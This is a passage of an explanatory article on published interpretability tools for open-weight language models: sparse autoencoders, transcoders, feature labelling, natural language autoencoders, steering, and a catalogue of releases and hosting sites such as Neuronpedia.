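# Publishing interpretability tools for open AI models: reasons, uses, risks and norms

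## What are interpretability artifacts, and how are they made?

An interpretability artifact is a published resource for studying the internals of one particular AI model. Some artifacts split the numbers a model computes into parts that a person can name. Others are lists of those names, recordings of the numbers themselves, or second models trained to describe the numbers in words. Google, Alibaba's Qwen team, Anthropic and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, among others, have made artifacts and released them for free, mostly for language models whose weights are public. The usual justification is safety. A model's output does not show how the model arrived at it, and researchers who can follow the computation may find faults that testing from outside would miss. The strength of that justification, and whether the artifacts also help people who want to misuse a model, depend a lot on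 what the artifacts are and how people make them.

### Open weights and activations

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The user of a closed model sends text to a company's server and gets text back, while someone who has the weights can stop the computation at any point, copy the intermediate results and change them before the model continues. Without the matching weights, people can look at an artifact but do little else with it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained such a tool on OpenAI's closed GPT-4, but the public got only a viewer for it. The versions outsiders could download and run were for the small, open GPT-2.

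Researchers call the intermediate results activations. One activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives; each adds its result to it. In a simplified version of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, one layer does this:

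x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the natural place to look for what a model has computed so far. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*), a thousand-token prompt fills the stream with about 147 million numbers.

Reading these numbers one at a time rarely works, because a single unit in the network, a neuron, tends to be active in unrelated contexts. This property is called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, which is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so assigns each concept to a direction that runs across many neurons. This is called superposition.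 A list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold any number of directions that overlap somewhat, and the overlap does limited harm as long as few of the concepts occur together. If the hypothesis holds, the task is to recover these directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An ordinary autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through an internal code, which is traditionally smaller than the input so that the network has to find a concise description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sparse autoencoder's code can be far larger than the input, but is constrained by allowing only a few entries to be active at once.

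Call the activation x and suppose it holds n numbers. The SAE has a dictionary of M directions, each of them also a list of n numbers, with M many times larger than n. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds an offset b, which gives every direction a score. A sparsity rule σ turns most of the scores into zeros. The decoder then takes each direction that still has a score, multiplies it by that score and adds up the results. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D and c is a second offset, the whole procedure is

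f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each learned direction is a feature (many papers prefer "latent"), and f records how active each feature is. For Qwen3-8B the Qwen Team's dictionaries hold 65,536 directions per layer, sixteen for every number in the activation, and the sparsity rule leaves 50 or 100 of them active on any token.

The sparsity rule has changed over the years. Early SAEs used a function called ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty on the total size of the remaining scores. That penalty (the L1 penalty) has an awkward side effect: it pushes down the scores of features that ought to be active, and the rebuilt activation comes out too small. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed JumpReLU, which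 gives each feature its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, otherwise 0

JumpReLU leaves scores above its threshold unchanged. The number of active features varies by token, whereas TopK gives every token the same number.

Training consists of running a great deal of text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and adjusting the SAE to reduce a loss. For a JumpReLU SAE the loss is

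L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second counts the active features, a quantity known as L0, and λ sets the penalty for each one. For a dictionary of a given size, fewer active features normally mean a larger reconstruction error. A TopK SAE needs only the first term because k fixes the number of active features.

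Two practical difficulties take up much of the engineering. The first is that the count of active features changes in jumps, so a small shift in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training procedure no information about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues address this by using scores close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change. The second is that many features die, meaning they stop being active during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features were dead without precautions. Initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that reactivates dead features cut the share to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features.

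### A worked example

As a small example, suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If both offsets are zero and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, each direction's score is its dot product with the activation. The scores are then 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0.

TopK with k = 1 keeps only the last of these. The decoder computes 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which reconstructs the original activation exactly from a single feature. The table compares this with other ways of treating the same scores, using a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active feature.

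| Treatment of the scores | Scores kept | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Active features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 | 3 | 4.30 |
| Keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.2, 1.6, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1.8 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| ReLU, offset b = −1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) | 2.56 | 1 | 2.66 |

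Keeping all the scores counts the same content twice. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) also gives a perfect copy, and only the penalty on active features makes the single direction preferable. The last row shows why plain ReLU fell out of favour. To set the score of 1.6 to zero, it has to subtract 1.6 from every score, including the one that should be kept.

Reconstructing an activation perfectly from one feature is easy in two dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one active feature at a time (k = 1) could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but would reveal no structure. Low error with few active features is therefore a reason to examine a dictionary, but someone still has to check whether its directions correspond to anything.

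### Steering

A direction that serves to read an activation can also serve to change it. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. If h is the activation, d the direction and α the strength, the formula is

h′ = h + αd

Steering the example activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) with α = 1 changes it to (1.8, 2.4) and raises the feature's score from 2.0 to 3.0. With α = −2, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the score falls to 0. Because directions overlap, steering with α = 1 also raises the other two scores, from 1.2 to 1.8 and from 1.6 to 2.4. Real dictionaries have the same problem on a larger scale, which is one reason strong steering can have unintended effects.

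The model then continues its computation from h′. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes little compute, and the model behaves as before once steering is switched off. The Qwen Team give two examples. In one, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt with stray Chinese text. Ranking the features by their activity on that answer revealed a strongly active feature for Chinese, and suppressing it produced an answer wholly in English. In the other, amplifying a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical literary style.

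Finding the right feature is often the harder part. One method is to collect texts that show the property and texts that don't, run both through the SAE, and pick the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets. Another is to search the feature labels, if someone has written them.

### Transcoders and the tracing of computations

An SAE describes what is present in an activation at one point in a model, but not how the model gets from there to the next point, mostly because of the MLP in between. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. A researcher with an SAE at each point can show that the first feature helps activate the second on a given sentence. But the MLP is nonlinear, so the strength of the link changes with the input. That one result doesn't show whether English surnames would also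 help activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays inactive in some sentences with Polish surnames.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. It has the same parts as an SAE, but its training target differs. It receives what goes into the MLP and learns to produce what comes out, again with few features active:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

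Each transcoder feature has a direction along which it reads and another along which it writes. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is then a product:

contribution = a × (d · e)

Here a is the activity of the earlier feature, d is the direction along which it writes, and e is the direction along which the later feature reads. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and e is (0, 1), their dot product is 0.8. The earlier feature then contributes 1.6 when its activity is 2.0 and 0.4 when its activity is 0.5. Only a depends on the prompt, because the dot product comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for all inputs. A researcher can therefore learn something general about the connection without running any text. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a feature in GPT-2 to find which tokens in the vocabulary would activate it most. The list included "owsky", "zyk"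 and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

Part of what an MLP does is close to a plain linear map, and a transcoder wastes features on imitating it. The skip transcoder gives that part its own route, a matrix S that leads straight from input to output:

x̂ = Df + Sx + c

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Splicing the SAE into Google's Gemma 2 2B raised the model's prediction loss by 1.6 per cent, while splicing in the skip transcoder raised it by 0.53 per cent. The skip transcoder's features also scored somewhat better on automatic tests of whether a short description fits them. SAEs still have the advantage that they can be applied directly to the residual stream, while a transcoder is tied to a particular component.

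Even so, a model may spread one step of work over several layers, and per-layer tools then show the same thing again and again. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deals with this by letting a feature read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The rebuilt MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of every layer up to ℓ:

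ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Such a transcoder can replace all of a model's MLPs at once, producing a rough copy that Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their largest one for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and every direct link between features is linear. These links form an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, input tokens and leftover errors, and whose edges are the contributions between them. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes but loses a fifth of the behaviour explained.

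One of their graphs shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Paths run from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, and then to a feature for producing "DAG". Šekrst and Geld describe a test that goes further. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph shows a feature for Texas becoming active along the way. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento", which is consistent with the multi-step computation shown in the graph.

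That last step makes a graph evidence about the original model, because the graph by itself describes only the stand-in. The method also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports, from a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. Size is a further limit. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of Google's five Gemma 3 models. For all five, they supplied skip transcoders at every layer and crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on several layers (four in this case).

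### Labels

A newly trained dictionary is a set of numbered directions without names. Šekrst and Geld stress that nothing in the training rewards readability. A dictionary of incomprehensible directions would do equally well on the training loss if it reconstructed the activations. Another language model usually names the directions afterwards, because one dictionary can hold a million of them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out an open-source procedure for this. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature they show a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, forty snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what the snippets have in common. A scoring model then gets the description and has to use it on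 other snippets, in one of several ways:

- In detection, it picks out the snippets in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.
- In simulation, the oldest and most expensive method, it predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- Intervention scoring works differently. The researchers steer the model with the feature and measure whether the resulting text makes the description easier to guess.

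The labels vary a lot in quality. "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another label, which covered proper nouns and common nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56, where guessing would score about 0.5. Fuzzing agreed best with human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A label's quality depends heavily on which snippets the labelling model is given. If it is given only those where the feature is most active, the label tends to be crisp but too narrow, while a sample from the whole range can make the label too vague to be useful.

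The procedure is cheap enough to apply to whole dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels costs about $200. Scoring is more expensive. Fuzzing costs $676 per 100,000 features, while token-by-token simulation with the same model would cost $18,700. EleutherAI, where the procedure originated, estimates that earlier methods would have cost around $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features.

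A label obtained in this way is a hypothesis about the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats such labels as claims to be tested on new examples and on near misses that should leave the feature inactive. A label can be wrong in several ways and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label claiming that it responds to every "stop" scored highly because the scoring method mostly checked whether the label covered the active cases and hardly penalised it for also covering inactive ones. A label may also describe something that often accompanies the real trigger, and then fail on different text.

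Other features are hard to describe by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words related to reputation, but the contexts in which it is active have no simple description. Even a correct label may fit many features in the same dictionary, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines. Anyone who searches a public dictionary for "deception" and steers with the first result is relying on the label to be correct and to identify the right feature.

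### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more recent kind of artifact, which has no dictionary and uses ordinary English as the code between encoder and decoder. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation where a word would normally enter and writes a few short paragraphs of text. The activation reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The loss is the same reconstruction error as before, ‖h − ĥ‖².

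Both copies first train on activations paired with another model's summaries of the preceding text. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. The reconstructions captured 0.3 to 0.4 of the variation in activations after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. Editing an explanation can also steer the model. When the model was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and changed related words to match. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the residual stream. The rhyme changed accordingly in about half of the attempts.

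An NLA's output needs no labelling, which is the attraction, but it reads fluently whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations sometimes mention details absent from the text, though the general theme is usually right. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward tests only whether the words suffice to identify an activation, and words can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. The readable style comes from the practice stage and from a penalty for drifting away from it, since any code that allowed accurate reconstruction would do well on reconstruction error alone. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), notes that an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, which is too many to run it on every token of a long transcript.

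### What a release contains

A release consists mainly of weight files, which contain the matrices and offsets of each SAE or transcoder, or the two language models of an NLA. The weights are made for one model, and each SAE or transcoder is made for one place in that model. *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs for three places in each layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP), at several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. One dictionary of 65,536 directions for Qwen3-8B has about 537 million parameters in its encoder and decoder, so a set for all 36 layers has more than 19 billion, over twice as many as the model itself. Google distributes the *Gemma Scope 2* weights through the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a licence (CC-BY-4.0) that permits reuse with attribution.

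Code for loading the artifacts, and sometimes for training new ones, comes next. A different group may provide it. For example, the open library *circuit-tracer* takes a model with existing transcoders, computes the attribution graph for a prompt and displays it in a browser. Users can then set features to new values to see whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

Labels and activation data make the weights usable for people who cannot process millions of tokens themselves. The activation data is usually the snippets on which each feature was most active, with the activation values. Neuronpedia, a website for artifacts from many developers, hosts much of this data and offers labels, top snippets and other metadata as bulk downloads. Visitors can also look up a feature, steer a model or trace a prompt there without installing anything. When Anthropic released NLAs for open models,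 Neuronpedia put two of them online, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. According to the site's own account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), each user can send these NLAs 120 requests an hour by program, each covering up to 16 tokens, and researchers can ask for higher limits. An example notebook shows how to send the requests. Google's suite also has a tutorial, which McDougall adapted from the one for its predecessor.

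## Who has released what?

Most of the published artifacts come from three kinds of publisher. Google and Alibaba's Qwen team have published tools for their own open models. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and publishes tools for other companies' open models. Much of the rest comes from outside groups, including the interpretability company Goodfire, the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. The table lists the main releases by date.

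| Date | Releaser | Model covered | Artifact | Scale | Own model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Joseph Bloom | GPT-2 Small | SAEs | Residual stream, every layer | No |
| 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 Small | SAEs | Weights for GPT-2; only a viewer for GPT-4 | Yes |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | SAEs, one set of transcoders | Over 2,000 SAEs | Yes |
| 2024 | OpenMOSS | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs (Llama Scope) | Dictionaries of about 32,000 features | No |
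| January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | SAEs | One layer of each model | No |
| June 2025 | Anthropic Fellows | Gemma 2 2B and other open models | Circuit-tracing library | Any model with suitable transcoders | No |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders | Every layer of ten models | Yes |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | An experimental model for Python code | Viewer and neuron labels | MLP neurons and residual channels | Yes |
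| By May 2026 | Qwen Team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | SAEs | 14 groups, every layer | Yes |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and others | NLAs | One layer in each of the two hosted online | No |
| May 2026 | Decode Research | Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B, 31B) | SAEs | One layer of each model on Neuronpedia | No |
| June 2026 | Anthropic and Neuronpedia | 37 open models | Attention-head data | Over 36,000 heads | No |
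| July 2026 | Anthropic and Neuronpedia | 36 open models | Jacobian lenses | Models up to Llama 70B | No |
| November 2026 | Goodfire | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neuron atlas | The model's own MLP neurons | No |

For the circuit-tracing library and OpenAI's Python model, the date is that of Neuronpedia's announcement.

### From GPT-2 to whole model families

The earliest entries are for GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and is small enough for an individual to study on modest hardware. Bloom published SAEs for its residual stream at every layer. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* describes how the site then automatically labeled Bloom's features. The site also let visitors test the features on new text, because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead.

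Larger models were harder for outsiders to study. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed that work on more modern models had mostly used SAEs at a single layer of the residual stream. Much of this work was also on proprietary models, which made it hard for other researchers to build on.

Google DeepMind responded by training SAEs on every layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). With three sites in each layer and two dictionary sizes for each site, that makes 408 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions of each at different sparsity levels, which brings the total above 2,000. The dictionaries hold more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. The release covered only three layers of the 27B model and three of the instruction-tuned 9B model (the version trained further to follow users' requests),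 and it included transcoders only for the 2B model.

*Gemma Scope 2* filled most of these gaps in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Every layer has SAEs and transcoders with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, at two levels of sparsity. Four layers in each model have a wider range of settings, with residual-stream dictionaries of up to a million features. The trained networks have over a trillion parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in the first suite. Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team believed Gemma Scope 2 was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

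The instruction-tuned versions matter more than the parameter count because refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) are behaviours of chat models. The first suite covered three layers of one chat model, while the second covers every layer of five. Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 features for locating a behaviour. It recommends skip transcoders for tracing computations, possibly the smaller ones, since attribution graphs for the bigger models can take a great deal of compute.

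The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* covers three Qwen3 models and four Qwen3.5 models, with two groups of SAEs for each. Each group has one SAE per layer, and the seven models have 272 layers in total, so the suite contains 544 SAEs, all for the residual stream. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. For these, the Qwen Team also trained SAEs with 64 directions for every number in the activation. Only the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B come from an instruction-tuned model. The suite can be used to find features and steer with them, but it has no transcoders, so someone who wants an attribution graph has to get those elsewhere.

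OpenAI has also published artifacts for one of its own models, an experimental one that people don't use as a product. It trained the model on Python code so that most of the weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections to follow. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the viewer that Neuronpedia built for the model with OpenAI. Visitors can select a neuron and see which parts of the residual stream it reads from and writes to.

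Ordinary labelling methods did badly on this model, returning descriptions such as "snippets of code". Lin and colleagues wrote a labeller specifically for Python, which gave more useful descriptions, such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to label each neuron twice, because both positive and negative activations carry meaning in this model. One neuron, for example, is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function name "sorted". Lin and colleagues warn that the work still needs validation before researchers rely on it. Unlike the Google and Qwen suites, this release does not give access to the internals of a model that people were already using.

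### Tools for other companies' models

Anthropic has no open-weight Claude model to document, so it releases methods together with versions trained on Gemma, Llama or Qwen. These releases began in 2025 with *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and a colleague named Piotrowski developed as Anthropic Fellows. Neuronpedia announced it that June on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, as its first collaboration with Anthropic. The Assistant Axis, a tool by other Anthropic Fellows for monitoring and stabilising the character a chat model adopts, followed in January 2026.

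Three further releases between May and July 2026 dealt with different parts of a model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool for studying attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. Each head has its own pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on. The tool helps researchers work out why information moved from one token to another, which ordinary attribution graphs leave out.

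Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, put data for more than 36,000 attention heads online and gave an example from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 192 heads. They found an induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that has occurred before, by sorting the heads by a precomputed score. When a text repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", this head attends at each step to the token that came next in the previous occurrence.

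Later in the same month as *HeadVis*, Anthropic released NLA training code and finished NLAs for several open models. According to Lin and Chanin, the two NLAs on Neuronpedia read layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Users therefore get descriptions of only one layer in each model.

In July, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens, which has to be fitted to each model, lists concepts that are active in the model's internal state even if they never appear in its answer. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" appears at the top of the lens's list while the model is working out the answer. Neuronpedia did much of the work of extending the method to other companies' models. Within days of the launch, it was offering ready-made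 lenses for 36 models and asking users to contribute more.

OpenMOSS, a group outside the big laboratories, has also worked on the attention problem. It extended circuit tracing by giving attention its own interpretable features, which appear in the graph next to the transcoder features. Users can then see which pairs of features caused the model to attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia has offered such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026.

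### Gaps that outsiders fill

Interpretability tools for Llama have come largely from outside Meta. Meta released the weights, but Neuronpedia's index lists Llama dictionaries from OpenMOSS, EleutherAI and Goodfire and none from Meta. Meta researchers have contributed a set of transcoders, which *circuit-tracer* has been able to load since April 2026.

Llama 3.3 70B is the largest model with an SAE in the table. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes two SAEs, one trained on layer 50 of the larger model and the other on layer 19 of the smaller one. On average, 121 features are active per token in the 70B model's SAE and 91 in the 8B model's. Goodfire had already been using both SAEs in Ember, its programming interface for steering models. To assess them, it asked for behaviours such as "talk like a pirate" and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the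 steered answers from 0 to 10.

Outsiders also train SAEs for models that a developer's suite leaves out. Adam Karvonen trained them for the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3, and David Chanin for the 0.8B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5, all of which *Qwen-Scope* omits. Andy Arditi trained SAEs for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Most of this work covers a single layer near the middle. Lin and Chanin's list of 14 new SAEs from the spring of 2026 has one layer for each model. Bloom's set for GPT-2 Small covered every layer, but that model is tiny by current standards. One middle layer is often enough to find a feature and steer with it. But tracing how the model arrived at an answer requires transcoders at every layer, and for large models these have mostly come from the developer.

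Gemma 4 is the clearest current gap. Google published the models in April 2026 but appears not to have released a suite of interpretability tools for them. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation covered only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 in August, and Neuronpedia's October index lists no Google suite for Gemma 4. Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but it didn't rule out further releases.

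Decode Research had put its own SAEs for Gemma 4 online by May (Neuronpedia, 2026). They cover three of the models, and Neuronpedia has SAEs for one layer of each. Caleb DeLeeuw has trained experimental NLAs for the smallest of the three on a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

These substitutes can fail on a different version of the same model. Decode trained its SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B on the base model, and *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that they fail completely on the instruction-tuned version, where their reconstructions are much worse than guessing the average activation every time. After further training on activations from the instruction-tuned model, they captured between 81 and 87 per cent of the variation. A user who chose the original SAEs by model name alone would have got meaningless results. Google avoids this problem by supplying separate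 artifacts for each version of Gemma 3.

The non-profit institute Ai2 is more open than almost any other developer, but it leaves publishing interpretability tools to others. On 30 November 2026 it announced four releases for the week, none of which it describes as an interpretability tool: a family of small language models, a research agent, an agent for navigating the web, and a multimodal model.

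The Olmicro family has five models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It comes with training code, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published the next day, also offers a model with its code and data.

Ai2's releases let researchers study how a model came to behave as it does. In September, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's training data to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, which no dictionary alone could have shown. To study the internals of the Olmo 3 models, researchers can use SAEs by Chanin for the 7B model and by Bartosz Cywiński for the 32B model, again at one layer each.

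Goodfire's newest release, an atlas of neurons, does not use dictionaries. It accompanies *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B directly. Tigges and colleagues dispute the premise behind SAEs, that single neurons respond to unrelated things. They say that most neurons have one main function, which a short description can capture, and that AI agents can write the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron.

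Their approach makes gaps in coverage easier to fill, because every open-weight model comes with its neurons. An outsider who wants to document a new model needs labels for those neurons but doesn't need a new dictionary. The day before Goodfire's publication, Neuronpedia announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

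Artifacts from many releasers are easier to use when they can all be loaded the same way. SAELens, an open-source library that Chanin maintains with volunteers, makes this possible for the published SAEs it lists. A user can load one in a few lines of code by giving the name of the release and the SAE's identifier. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page on Hugging Face gives instructions for loading the suite with SAELens. Chanin's *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which includes dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, can be loaded the same way. A researcher can therefore compare an official dictionary with an outsider's for the same model without writing new software.

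SAELens also has a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features. Because the researchers made these features, they can check directly how many an SAE recovers. This isn't possible in a real model, where nobody knows the true features.

Neuronpedia is a site for browsing SAEs, while SAELens is a tool for loading them. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. According to the site's own history, it began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, built on OpenAI's data and code. It added SAEs later, so the neuron data of November 2026 returns to its original subject.

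Neuronpedia now holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and visitors can search over 50 million features. In a typical entry from Llama Scope, GPT-4o mini labeled the feature "mentions of the word 'head' in various forms".

Neuronpedia covers far fewer dictionaries than have been published. In June 2026 it had pages for three of the 544 *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, one from a middle layer of each of the 2B, 9B and 27B models. Users could download the rest but had to produce the labels and example texts themselves.

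It is also unusual for a host because Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and most of the outsiders in the table present their work there, and Anthropic is one of its funders. Lin made the code and about four terabytes of data public in March 2025, so another group could run a copy if the site closed.

### What stays private

Laboratories have built the same kinds of artifact for their closed models but have not released them. OpenAI has not released the weights of the dictionary it trained on GPT-4 in 2024. Anthropic used NLAs in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's announcement discusses the results, but the company has released trained NLAs only for open models. Google's two suites cover Gemma but not Gemini, its closed family.

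Outsiders can therefore test whether Anthropic's method works on Gemma 3 27B, but they can't check what Anthropic reports about Claude. Publishing a dictionary for Claude would not be enough, because its users would also need Claude's activations.

Some training data stays private even for open models. *Qwen-Scope* trained its SAEs on unpublished in-house pretraining data, and Lieberum and colleagues used unpublished text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. Outsiders can apply the SAEs to any text, but they can't rerun the training to see how much the features would change.

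## Why do developers publish them?

Developers give different reasons for publishing interpretability artifacts. Google DeepMind says it wants to help safety researchers, Alibaba says it wants to make Qwen models easier to develop, and Anthropic says it wants to let other researchers try its method. Developers don't mention in their announcements that a release can also bring them free research, recruits, customers and a reputation for caring about safety. Reputation is the hardest of these to assess, because a company might publish the same files whether it cares about safety or only wants to look as if it does.

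### Stated reasons

Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team says Gemma Scope 2 is meant to help the AI safety community. The team hopes researchers will use it to debug unexpected behaviour, audit AI agents and develop safeguards against problems such as jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. It credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, on identifying secret information in a model, and on training safer models. In the technical report, McDougall and colleagues write that they were encouraged by the quality of this outside work and want to accelerate it.

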